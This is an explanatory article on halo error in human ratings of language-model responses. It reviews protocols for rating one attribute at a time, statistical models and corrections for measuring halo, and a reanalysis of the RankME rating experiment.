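# Rating One Attribute at a Time: Protocols That Reduce Halo in Human Judgments of Model Responses

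## What halo error is and which protocols are meant to reduce it

Halo error occurs when a rater's general impression of something, good or bad, influences the scores they give its separate qualities. It matters for language models because researchers and developers often judge a model by asking people to score its answers on several qualities. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened, and it replies with three fluent, confident paragraphs of canal history that give the year as 1859. Digging began that year, but the canal opened in 1869. A rater scores the reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance and style. It may well deserve a 5 for style and relevance, but not for correctness, because the one fact the user asked for is wrong. A rater who enjoyed the prose and doesn't know the date can easily give it a 5 for correctness too.

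An *attribute* is a named quality of a response, such as correctness or style, that receives its own score. An *overall score* is a single rating of how good the response is as a whole. In *joint rating*, one person scores all the attributes of a response in one task, as the rater of the canal answer did.

An overall score is cheaper to collect than separate attribute scores, but it hides what kind of fault a response has. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, give the example of two summaries, one fluent but with factual errors and the other accurate but clumsily written. Both can get the same overall score, but anyone looking for faults in a model needs to know which kind of summary it wrote. Overall scores cause a similar problem when models are compared. *Style Over Substance* (2023) argues that combining accuracy,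 detail, relevance and language into one number leaves each judge to decide how much each attribute counts, and proposes rating models on several attributes separately. In training, developers use a reward model, which learns to predict human scores, to push a language model towards answers that people would score highly. Attribute scores let them reward correctness and style separately.

All of this depends on the scores carrying different information. If three scores repeat one impression, they tell the developer no more than one score would, and the canal answer is recorded as accurate. A reward model trained on enough such cases will use polish as a sign of accuracy, and a comparison of two models on correctness may actually measure how well they write.

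In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation and found that 98% named the qualities being evaluated. These included relevance across many kinds of task, coherence very often for stories, and correctness most of all for question answering. Only about half of the papers reported any guidelines for the raters. Among papers that gave the number of raters, three was the most common number. A correctness score in this literature may therefore come from three raters, with no reported guidelines for judging correctness.

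### Why telling raters to judge separately is not enough

The obvious remedy is an instruction to keep the scores apart. The US army had already tried that when Thorndike (1920), the psychologist who gave the halo effect its name, examined its officers' ratings. The officers scored men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and their instructions demanded very emphatically that they estimate each quality independently of the others. Yet in one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they move in lockstep.)

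Thorndike found such correlations "too high and too even". One would expect intelligence to correlate much more with leadership than with physique, but in that officer's scores the two correlations were nearly the same. Three other raters showed a milder version, with an average correlation of .31 between physique and intelligence. Thorndike saw the same error in ratings of flying skill, a specialised ability that he thought could hardly correlate above .40 with general ability as an officer. His argument depends on a judgement of how closely such qualities could really be correlated, so it does not prove the error. He concluded that raters were unable to treat a man as a compound of separate qualities and score each by itself.

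Officers rating men they know are some way from a rater with a model's response on the screen. The officers may have been filling gaps in their memory, and the rater of a response can simply look again. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested raters who had only just seen what they were rating. They filmed two interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a marked accent, who was warm and flexible in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students watched one version, said how much they would like him as a teacher, and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing. Most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. A further 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference came from the impression he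 made and not from how he looked. (A silent film cannot settle the matter for the accent.)

The students did not notice any of this. Most said that liking or disliking the lecturer had not affected their other ratings, and some insisted on this heatedly when questioned further. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, manner and accent had made them dislike him. Raters like these, if told to judge each attribute separately, would be sure they already did. Raters' accounts of their own reasons also deserve some caution. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's feedback on language models, participants scored from 1 to 100 how much various attributes had mattered in their choice of a favourite response. Good writing averaged 82.5 and factuality 79.3. If the good writing had also made some answers seem more factual, the participants might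 well have been unaware of it.

Halo can also affect ratings of things other than people. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* (Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann) reviews it in consumers' ratings of brands. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models, where fluent, easy-to-read prose creates a general impression that affects ratings of attributes such as truthfulness. The second is a position paper that draws on psychology and reports no rating experiment. It does include a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, 9 of which measured factual correctness and completeness with scales that record the rater's perception, where halo would do the most harm.

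Dandage (1978), in *The Effects of Halo Reduction Training on Individuals Varying in Cognitive Complexity*, cites a 1974 study by Follman and colleagues in which merely instructing raters to consider each item independently did not significantly reduce halo, though it may have had a small benefit. Li and Chaturvedi told language models acting as judges that no other attribute should influence the score. Their combined measure of accuracy and independence rose from 61.6 to 61.7 for one model and from 62.1 to 62.3 for another, but fell from 62.1 to 60.8 for the third. Language models may fail at this for different reasons than people do, so the result is only suggestive about people.

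Evaluators still write such instructions, sometimes at length. The guidelines for judging fluency in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) exclude factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and length, and add that a false sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly. Such instructions are useful because a rater cannot isolate an attribute without knowing what it excludes. But they only define what the score should mean, and the officers in 1920 showed halo even though they knew that.

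### Halo error and true correlation

A model that knows a subject well will tend to give answers that are both correct and relevant, so an honest rater's scores for the two attributes will rise and fall together. The *true correlation* between two attributes is the degree to which they go together in the responses themselves. Older work on ratings confusingly calls this "true halo", as in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, although it involves no error. *Halo error*, in the strict sense, is the part of the correlation between attribute scores that comes from the rater's impression and not from the responses. Nisbett and Wilson held that correlations between ratings could not by themselves show that the halo effect exists, because people with pleasant personalities might, on average, actually be better looking. A protocol that works should remove halo error without changing the true correlation.

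Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished two ways an impression can affect a score. In the weak form, the rater has missing or ambiguous information about an attribute and relies on the impression instead, as when the rater does not know when the canal opened. In the strong form, the rater has enough information to judge the attribute separately, but the impression changes the judgement anyway, as when a rater knows that the date is wrong and still gives a 4 because the rest is so well written. More information should reduce the weak form but may have no effect on the strong form.

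It also matters whether raters share the impression. *Shared halo* affects most raters in the same way, for instance because the same fluent prose impresses them all or because they hold the same assumptions. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of research on rating errors, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) recall the "logical error" that Newcomb described in 1931, in which raters presuppose that certain behaviours belong together. If most people assume that someone who writes well is well informed, most will overrate the canal answer. *Individual halo* is specific to one rater's impression of one response, as when a rater loves canals or finds this particular answer pompous. Researchers use statistical models to look for it in the part of the scores that depends on the pairing of rater and response, rather than on either alone.

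Averaging over several raters reduces individual halo, because one rater's overly high scores offset another's overly low ones. It does not reduce shared halo, which can also make agreement between raters misleading. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different raters give the same response the same score on the same attribute. *Rating accuracy* is how close ratings are to reference scores, which experts set or which follow from how a researcher built the example, such as by planting a false date. If ten raters all miss the false date and give the response a 5 for correctness, they agree perfectly but their accuracy is poor.

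Li and Chaturvedi face this difficulty when they check whether their human reference scores suffer from the same problem as the machine judges. They compare annotator agreement on texts whose attributes received similar scores with agreement on texts whose attributes received different ones. Agreement was about the same in both groups, and they infer that the human scores are less likely to be affected, since halo would have affected annotators by different amounts. That reasoning holds for individual halo, but agreement would have been just as high if all the annotators had leaned the same way.

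### Six protocols and the step at which each acts

Psychologists who study how people are rated had remedies for halo error long before language models existed. Dandage lists seven, including carefully defined traits, scales tied to described behaviour, rater training and the use of more than one rater. The protocols for rating model responses only partly overlap with that list. These protocols are easier to tell apart if rating is divided into steps. A rater reads the response, forms an impression, checks as much as they choose to, compares the response with some standard, and records a score.

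In *isolated rating*, each task covers only one attribute. This changes how raters read, because someone scoring only correctness can look for names and dates and pay less attention to cadence. Symonds proposed a version for rating people in 1925. *Not What, But How* (2026), an audit of chatbot responses to Reddit posts, uses a current version in which two annotators checked labels for four characteristics of the responses on four spreadsheets, each with its own instructions. The same two people worked through all four sheets, so an impression from the first could still affect their judgments on the last.

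*Separate rater pools* assign each attribute to different people, so a correctness rater's liking for an answer doesn't affect its style score. However, the correctness raters still read the same fluent prose, which can influence their own scores, and the design doesn't protect them from this shared halo.

An *anchored rubric* sets the standard for raters by defining each point of the scale with a description or an example. A 2 for correctness, for instance, might mean "gets the main fact wrong, though the background is right". The canal answer is a 2 under that rubric, however well it reads, provided the rater knows the date.

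*Frame-of-reference training* also acts on the standard, but before the actual rating begins. Raters practise on examples, and a trainer tells them the correct score for each attribute and why it is correct. This differs from training that teaches raters to avoid errors such as halo. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared the two approaches in an experiment.

*Checking tools* are for raters who don't know a fact they need to judge, such as when a canal opened. A search engine, a source document or a list of single claims to verify helps at the checking step, where the rater might otherwise take confident wording as evidence. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a response into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), annotators marked one sentence at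 a time as factual or not, with the full response alongside for context, and the researchers encouraged them to search online when unsure.

The *order of scores* affects how raters record their judgments. A form can ask for the overall score before or after the attribute scores. A rater who gives a high overall score first may want the attribute scores to agree with it. Scoring the attributes first means the rater has considered each one before giving an overall score, though the first attribute on the form could then influence the others. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, students rated how much they liked the lecturer before they rated his attributes.

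## How halo is measured, and why a lower correlation does not prove better ratings

An evaluator can test one of these protocols by collecting scores with and without it and comparing the correlations between attributes. Suppose correctness and style correlate .40 when one person scores both and .25 when different people do. This drop doesn't prove that the protocol worked, because halo error is only one of several things that affect the correlation. A simple model of a score shows how they combine and why ratings that correlate .25 can be worse than the lower correlation suggests.

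### A model of a score

Suppose that a rater's score for the correctness of a response is the sum of four parts:

score = true attribute value + shared halo + individual halo + noise

The true value is how correct the response is. The two kinds of halo are the amounts by which the raters' shared impression and this rater's own impression move the score. Noise is random variation, such as the effect of a lapse of attention, and it varies from score to score. A style score has the same four parts, with its own true value and noise. In this model, an impression adds the same amount to the style score as to the correctness score, and the four parts are unrelated to one another.

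*Variance* measures how widely a quantity varies across responses. Suppose the true values of each attribute have a variance of 1, shared halo has a variance of 0.2, individual halo 0.3 and noise 0.5. These parts are unrelated, so their variances add up, and each score has a variance of 2.0. *Covariance* measures how far two quantities vary together, and dividing it by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation. Suppose true correctness and true style have a covariance of 0.3. Both have a variance of 1, so their true correlation is .30.

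The covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances between each part of one and each part of the other. Nearly all of these are zero here because the parts are unrelated. The only others are the true covariance and the variance of any part that occurs in both scores. Both kinds of halo occur in both scores if one rater gives them, but only shared halo does if different raters give them.

| | One rater gives both scores | A different rater gives each score |
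|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shared halo | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Individual halo | 0.3 | 0 |
| Covariance of the two scores | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correlation (covariance ÷ 2.0) | .40 | .25 |

Using separate raters therefore removes individual halo from the covariance, but not shared halo. Each score still contains its own rater's individual halo. A correctness rater who finds the canal answer pompous may still mark it down, but that reaction no longer affects the style score as well. In the model, each score correlates .71 with its true value under either design. Separate raters would make the scores more accurate only if the design also reduced halo or noise, for instance because people read more carefully when they have one attribute to judge.

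The correlation can also fall when nothing has improved. Suppose one rater still gives both scores but is tired, and the variance of the noise rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The covariance stays at 0.8 while the variance of each score rises to 3.0, so the correlation drops from .40 to .27 although the halo is unchanged. Averaging over raters can raise the correlation even as it reduces individual halo. If ten people each score both attributes, averaging cuts the variance of both individual halo and noise to a tenth, and the correlation rises slightly, from .40 to .41.

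Adding halo to the true covariance as a separate quantity is reasonable only if neither depends on the other. Solomonson and Lance (1997) tested this on performance ratings in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* and found no relationship between true correlation and halo error, whether they analysed individuals or groups. General impressions affected all the rated qualities to a similar degree, even though the true correlations varied widely. If this holds for model responses, choosing attributes that are barely related, such as correctness and punctuation, will not by itself protect an evaluator from halo. However, the raters worked partly from memory, so the amount of halo may well differ for responses on a screen.

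The earlier experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* fits the model less well. Participants rated sets of videotapes, and only extreme differences in true correlation reliably changed the correlation between the ratings. In the model, by contrast, raising the true covariance from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the one-rater correlation from .40 to .70. Observed correlations may therefore be an even poorer guide to the true ones than the model implies.

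How much halo error a rater shows also seems to depend on the particular work being rated. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that raters' halo errors were moderately stable when they rated the same people doing the same things. When the behaviour changed, the average stability coefficient was only .20, and when the people changed as well, it was .18. An evaluator therefore could not expect to identify halo-prone raters in a trial batch and remove them.

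### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers a correlation because the haphazard ups and downs of one score have no counterpart in the other. The *correction for attenuation*, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Reliability here means the share of a score's variance that does not come from random error. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply measurement theory to the evaluation of machine-written text. They warn that low reliability limits how high the correlation between two scores can be.

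In the example, two raters who score the same attribute have the true value and shared halo in common, so their scores have a covariance of 1.2 and a correlation of .60, which is the inter-rater reliability. Both attributes have the same reliability, so the correction divides by .60, which raises the correlation of .25 to .42 and the correlation of .40 to .67.

The uncorrected correlation of .25 is misleading. Shared halo supplies 0.2 of the 0.5 covariance, but noise lowers the correlation below its true value of .30. An evaluator who knew the true value would wrongly conclude that separate raters had removed all the halo and even exaggerated the difference between the attributes. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reports that several studies of real ratings had also found true correlations higher than the observed ones, as if halo were negative. Its reanalysis of two earlier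 datasets, one of them from the videotape experiment, supported the simpler explanation that raters showed ordinary positive halo and also rated inaccurately.

The corrected .67 also needs careful interpretation. Inter-rater reliability counts individual halo as random error because another rater would not repeat it, but when one rater gives both scores, that halo is still part of their covariance. The reliability that corrects only for noise is the correlation between a rater's scores and the same rater's fresh scores for the same responses. In the example it is .75, and dividing by it gives .53.

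The reliability estimate can itself be in dispute. For a single supervisor's rating of job performance, a widely used estimate is .52, from a meta-analysis of 40 samples totaling 14,650 people. Shen (2014) discusses the objection that this is too low, which would make the correction too large. In the example, using .52 rather than .60 would correct .25 to .48 instead of .42.

Corrections of this sort, applied to a large body of data, suggest that halo is substantial. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when one supervisor gave all the ratings and by 63% when one colleague did. (In the example, .67 is 60% higher than .42.) After they allowed for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted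 for 60% of the variance. Some of that may be real, since good workers are often good at several things, and some may be halo that raters share, which a comparison of correlations within and between raters cannot detect.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A high correlation, like those in Thorndike's data, might come from the qualities themselves or from the way someone measured them. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several qualities ("traits") by several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. Each rater can count as a method. With the numbers of the example, the table for two raters, Ana and Ben, looks like this:

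| | Ana: correctness | Ana: style | Ben: correctness | Ben: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: correctness | (.75) | | | |
| Ana: style | .40 | (.75) | | |
| Ben: correctness | .60 | .25 | (.75) | |
| Ben: style | .25 | .60 | .40 | (.75) |

The figures in parentheses are correlations between each rater's scores and the same rater's repeated scores. The two .40s are correlations between different attributes scored by one person. The square at the bottom left compares Ana with Ben. The two .60s on its diagonal show how well they agree about the same attribute, and the .25s beside them are correlations between different attributes scored by different people.

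Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Different people's scores for the same attribute should have a correlation clearly above zero. That correlation (.60 here) should be higher than the correlation between different attributes scored by different people (.25), and preferably higher than the correlation between different attributes scored by the same person (.40). The attributes that correlate most strongly with each other should also be the same in every part of the table, a requirement that only matters with at least three attributes. The contribution of the method is the one-person correlation minus the matching two-person correlation. Here that is .40 minus .25, or .15, which equals the individual halo variance of 0.3 divided by 2.0.

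Ratings often fail these tests. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, but ratings of a trait never correlated above .16 with a word-association test of that trait. Stanley (1961) observed that one rater's scores for different traits usually vary together more than different raters' scores for the same trait. This would happen in the model only if individual halo had a variance above 0.7, more than twice the value in the example.

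Language-model researchers have begun to use the matrix too. Xiao and colleagues recommend it for human ratings of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. When they analyzed such ratings, they found that the attributes were not clearly distinct. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to language models that play users with given personalities. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement but only 68% met all three. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were among the hardest traits to tell apart, and these two may really be correlated.

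The example passes every applicable test even though it contains shared halo, which adds .10 to each correlation between different scores in the table, including the agreement between Ana and Ben. Campbell and Fiske recognized that if two methods share a bias, all the correlations between them rise, and the table can then show only relative validity. The covariance of 0.5 between different attributes scored by different raters could be 0.3 true covariance plus 0.2 shared halo, or 0.5 true covariance and no shared halo, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

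How much this matters depends on how much halo is shared. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues found in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* that halo in personality ratings was mostly unique to each rater, which would make separate raters an effective remedy. But raters of a model's response all read the same prose, so shared halo may be a larger part of the problem there. Shared halo may also affect essay scores. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) found a common influence on the scores even when each attribute had its own raters.

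More complex statistical models split the variance into parts due to traits and parts due to methods. But these models often fail to reach a stable solution, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that researchers disagree on how to specify them.

### The case for abandoning halo indices

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the traditional view of halo and concluded that every major part of it was wrong or problematic. That view held that halo is a common rater error, that it raises correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgements, and that it does harm and should be removed. Indices of halo calculated from the ratings alone mix real correlation with error, and the consequences of the error are often unclear. Murphy and colleagues therefore proposed a moratorium on using such indices as outcomes in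 applied research.

One problem is that researchers use "halo" for several different measurements. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition. Saal and colleagues had already shown that the choice of measure can change which protocol looks better. Police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of scale, and the researchers measured halo in four ways. The ordinary graphic scale showed less halo when they measured it by the correlations between attributes. The other scale showed less when they measured it by how much each person's scores differed from one another, or by how far sergeants disagreed about whole people. A principal-component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in the scores, found no difference.

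*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of language models as essay graders, measured halo as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for factors such as essay quality and grader severity. The first comparison was between the models' grades for Portuguese essays and trained people's grades for English ones, and the models seemed to show at least as much halo as the people. When both used the same scoring instrument, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli reports both results and leaves open whether models show more halo than people.

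The moratorium would rule out much of the obvious evidence for the protocols, such as a table showing that attribute scores correlate less under isolated rating. Excluding such a table seems right if it is the only evidence. Together with inter-rater reliability, correlations can still show that individual halo has fallen, but they cannot show that the scores are closer to the truth. Some rater training has reduced halo without making ratings more accurate.

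### Accuracy and its components

The simplest measure of rating accuracy is the average squared difference between the ratings and the reference scores, but it lumps together quite different mistakes. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity*, divided it into four components. Cronbach's judges were predicting how other people would fill in a questionnaire. With responses in place of people and attributes in place of questions, the components are:

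- *Elevation*: whether the rater's scores are too high or too low on average.
- *Differential elevation*: whether the rater gets the differences between responses right, after averaging each response's attribute scores.
- *Stereotype accuracy*: whether the rater gets the differences between attributes right, after averaging over all responses.
- *Differential accuracy*: whether the rater knows which responses are strong on which attributes, once the other three kinds of difference are out of the way.

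Each component is a squared error, so a lower number means more accurate ratings. Suppose a rater scores two answers. The canal answer has reference scores of 2 for correctness and 5 for style, and a clumsy answer that gives the right year has 5 for correctness and 2 for style. The rater prefers the canal answer and gives it 4 on both attributes, and gives the other answer 3 on both. The errors are 2, −1, −2 and 1, and the average of their squares is 2.5. Elevation and stereotype accuracy contribute nothing, because the rater's overall average and the average for each attribute match the reference value of 3.5. Differential elevation contributes 0.25, because the two answers should have had the same average. The remaining 2.25 comes from differential accuracy, because the rater's scores don't show that the first answer is well written but wrong and the second is badly written but right, which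 is what attribute scores are meant to show.

A rater's overall impression can replace the information about each attribute, which flattens the differences between attributes. In the model of a score, the impression instead adds the same amount to every attribute. With two attributes and one rater, Cronbach's method divides an average squared error of 1.0 into 0.75 for differential elevation and 0.25 for differential accuracy. With separate raters, the total is still 1.0, but the two parts become 0.60 and 0.40. Differential accuracy gets worse because a single rater's bias cancels out when one compares a response's correctness with its style, while the biases of two different raters do not. Whether separate raters improve differential accuracy therefore depends on whether halo flattens the differences between attributes or shifts all the scores together.

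Cronbach also showed that drawing finer distinctions can make judgements worse. The spread of scores that minimizes a judge's squared error is the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. Suppose a rater without a search engine judges correctness poorly, with a correlation of .20, and true correctness has a variance of 1. Scores with the full true spread would have an average squared error of 1.6. Giving every response the average score would reduce the error to 1.0, and using the best spread, a fifth of the true one, would reduce it to 0.96. A protocol that pushes this rater to spread out the correctness scores could therefore reduce halo and increase error.

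All of this assumes that the reference scores are accurate, which is open to dispute. Saal and colleagues quote a description of the true performance score as an "eye-of-God-reality" that psychologists will never see. In practice, researchers usually average the scores of several experts, but averaging doesn't remove halo that the experts share. In the model, a large panel's scores for correctness and style would correlate .42 instead of the true .30. A protocol that removed shared halo from ordinary raters' scores would look less accurate than it was, because the reference scores would still contain that halo.

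The human scores for the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study came from online correction services, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli used these scores to set the zero point for judging severity, and checked that the ranking of the graders stayed the same without them. Xiao and colleagues worry more broadly that human evaluations of generated text are too inconsistent and hard to reproduce to serve as a gold standard without further checks.

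### Planting a defect

An evaluator can avoid some of these disputes by deliberately changing a response. For example, the evaluator could copy a version of the canal answer that gives the year as 1869 and change only the year, to 1859. Raters are then randomly assigned to score either the original or the copy. The copy should score lower on correctness but the same on style. If the average style score is 4.6 for the original and 4.2 for the copy, the false date has lowered it by 0.4. The evaluator can measure this effect without knowing the true correlation between correctness and style or the ideal style score for either version.

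Nisbett and Wilson's films of the lecturer worked in much the same way, varying the lecturer's warmth while keeping accent and other attributes the same. As Saal and colleagues point out, only an experiment can demonstrate halo in the strong form, where the rater had enough information to judge the attribute separately. Planted defects can also reveal halo that raters share. If every rater who notices the false date thinks a little less of the prose, the average style score falls, so the effect is visible even when raters agree.

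The edit must leave the other attributes unchanged. Swapping one year for another does this, but deleting a paragraph to make an answer incomplete also makes it shorter and perhaps clearer, so a change in the style score might be fair. Evaluators can also pair a response with a question it does not answer, which should lower relevance without changing fluency. In every case, they need to check that the score for the altered attribute changed. Otherwise, raters who missed the false date will give both versions the same style score and appear free of halo.

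It also matters which attribute the evaluator edits. In *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) compared three explanations of halo: a general impression influences every score, one conspicuous attribute influences the rest, or the rater fails to tell the attributes apart. They found the general impression explanation the most defensible but called for tests with other rating methods. If a conspicuous attribute is responsible instead, the effect may run in only one direction. For example, good prose could make a false answer seem true even if a false date doesn't make good prose seem bad. To find out, an evaluator would also need to keep the false date, rewrite the canal answer in clumsy sentences, and see whether its correctness score falls.

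## Experiments on rating one attribute at a time

Suppose an evaluator wants isolated ratings of fifty chatbot answers on correctness, relevance and style. The evaluator makes three batches, one for each attribute, each containing all fifty answers. Raters see only what they need to judge that batch's attribute. For correctness they need the question and the answer, and perhaps a source, but for style the answer alone may be enough. The evaluator shuffles each batch separately, so that the same answer doesn't follow a brilliant one every time. Raters finish one batch before starting the next, and can't see their earlier scores. If the same people rate all three batches, they should take them in different orders, because otherwise the same attribute would always be rated last, when raters are most tired.

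A rater who judges one attribute at a time can keep a single standard in mind. In joint rating, the rater decides what deserves a 3 for correctness, then for relevance, then for style, and the standard for correctness may have drifted by the next answer. Rating a batch of answers on one attribute also encourages raters to compare the answers with one another. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, describes a form used by the Dennison Manufacturing Company, on which a judge rated all the men on one ability before going on to the next. This "almost forced" the judge to compare one man with another. The usual form took the men one at a time, which made it easier to compare a man's judgement with his own tact. Hiding earlier scores may also help, since a rater who can't see that an answer got a 5 for style has less reason to match it.

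But a rater looking for dates still reads the whole answer, so the prose can create the same impression again with each reading. The rater may also remember the canal answer from an earlier batch. If halo mostly takes the strong form that Nisbett and Wilson described, in which the impression changes a score even though the rater has enough information, rearranging the task may do little to reduce it.

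One can also object to the aim of judging attributes in isolation. The psychologist Asch (1946) questioned whether general impressions are a source of error and whether people should judge each trait separately. He described a rival view, that a person may need the whole impression to see someone clearly. Judging part of an answer can also require seeing the whole. A paragraph about the start of digging in 1859 is useful background if the answer also gives the right opening date, but in the canal answer it helps to mislead. A rater who considers only relevance might miss this difference.

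### The RankME experiment

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared joint and isolated rating on restaurant descriptions of a sentence or two, which three systems had generated from lists of facts such as name, food and price range. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 outputs per system for naturalness (could a native speaker have produced this?), informativeness (does it give all the useful information in the list?) and quality. Quality was an overall score, since its question mentioned grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors".

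In the joint version, workers saw the list of facts and the text, and gave all three scores in one task. In the isolated version, they gave each score in a separate task. The researchers tried both versions with three scoring methods. The first was a six-point Likert scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference text has a fixed score, say 100, and a worker who finds the new text twice as good enters 200. The third, which the researchers call RankME, adds a ranking of the competing texts.

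The first number in each table cell comes from the joint task and the second from the isolated tasks. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which use only the rank order of the scores. The reliabilities are intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement that works for more than two raters.

| | Likert scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of naturalness and quality | .54 → −.01 | .44 → −.03 | .28 → −.04 |
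| Correlation of informativeness and quality | .00 → .54 | .48 → .71 | .55 → .74 |
| Correlation of naturalness and informativeness | .15 → −.18 | .03 → −.07 | .09 → −.08 |
| Reliability of naturalness | .07 → .12 | −.03 → .27 | .11 → .42 |
| Reliability of quality | .02 → .41 | .22 → .60 | .10 → .68 |
| Reliability of informativeness | .93 → .78 | .59 → .79 | .72 → .82 |

When workers scored naturalness and quality in separate tasks, the correlation between them disappeared with all three methods. The correlation between informativeness and quality rose, on the Likert scale from nothing to .54. An evaluator who counted every lower correlation as a success would therefore have to count the informativeness result as a failure.

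The joint Likert scores look very much like individual halo. Workers hardly agreed with one another about naturalness (.07) or quality (.02), yet the two scores correlated .54. If the same fluent sentences had impressed everyone, the workers would have agreed more, so the link between the two scores must have been largely specific to each worker.

Subtracting the two-person correlation from the matching one-person correlation, as with Ana and Ben, gives a rough estimate of halo. Novikova and colleagues do not give the two-person correlation, but Stanley noted that it tends to be lower than the agreement between raters on a single attribute, which was almost zero here. By this estimate, halo is about half of the variance. In *Halo in a Multidimensional Forced-Choice Performance Evaluation Scale*, King (1978) made the same calculation for published ratings of job performance and found that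 halo averaged 28% of the variance.

Some of the correlation between naturalness and quality may come from leniency. If a few workers score everything high and others score everything low, the two ratings will correlate even if nobody has a particular impression of any text. The same workers agreed almost perfectly about informativeness (.93), which counts against leniency in general, but people may well be more lenient on a vague question than on one they can check against a list.

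Novikova and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the correlations between ratings from single scores or from averages over the three workers. This hardly matters for the joint Likert scores, because when workers don't agree, averaging shrinks halo and noise by the same proportion and leaves the correlation unchanged.

It matters more for the isolated tasks, and so does who did them. If different workers did the naturalness and quality tasks, individual halo would no longer affect the correlation even if nobody judged any better, just as when Ana scores correctness and Ben scores style. Novikova and colleagues have released the ratings and the code for the tasks, so other researchers could look into this.

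### What the workers agreed about

The rise in reliability is harder to attribute to other causes. Agreement on quality rose from .02 to .41 on the Likert scale and from .10 to .68 with RankME, even though workers who scored quality saw the list of facts in both versions. The way scores were paired can't explain the rise either, because pairing doesn't affect how much workers agree on a single score. Reliability rose in eight of the nine comparisons and fell only for informativeness on the Likert scale, from .93 to .78.

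Better agreement probably also explains why informativeness and quality became more closely correlated. If their errors are unrelated, two scores with reliabilities of .93 and .02 can correlate at most about .14 (the square root of the product of the reliabilities), however closely the underlying judgements match. The quality scores in the joint Likert task were therefore too unreliable to correlate strongly with informativeness. Novikova and colleagues suggest that the correlation stayed high in the isolated tasks because raters saw the list of facts for both scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, since raters in the joint task also saw the list.

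Corrected for attenuation, the RankME correlation of .74 between quality and informativeness becomes .99, or about .82 if the .74 comes from averages over three workers and the reliabilities describe single workers. Both figures are rough because the formula wasn't designed for rank correlations. Either way, workers who scored overall quality by itself seem to have largely scored informativeness a second time. The question also mentioned grammar and fluency, but their scores had no correlation with naturalness. They may have agreed more because they all focused on whether any facts were missing, the one thing that was easy to check. I think that is the most natural reading of the table, and if so, the high reliability of .68 belongs to a score that was narrower than its definition.

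For the same reason, the much larger drop on the Likert scale, from .54 to −.01, is weaker evidence than the drop from .28 to −.04 with RankME. Isolated naturalness scores on the Likert scale had a reliability of only .12, so their correlation with quality could not have exceeded about .22, whatever the raters thought. With RankME the limit was about .53, and the correlation was still close to zero. The texts themselves may have contributed to that low correlation. Neither magnitude estimation nor RankME could separate the three systems on naturalness, and if nearly all the texts were equally fluent, fluency could have had little effect on ratings of quality.

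Novikova and colleagues also found that informativeness covered two different faults. They asked workers to tick one box if a text added information and another if it left some out. Among the systems, TGen ranked first on missing information and Slug2Slug ranked first on added information, but RankME did not distinguish the two systems on informativeness itself. For a chatbot, leaving out a fact and inventing one are very different problems, and a rater who scores "informativeness" in a separate task can still fail to distinguish them.

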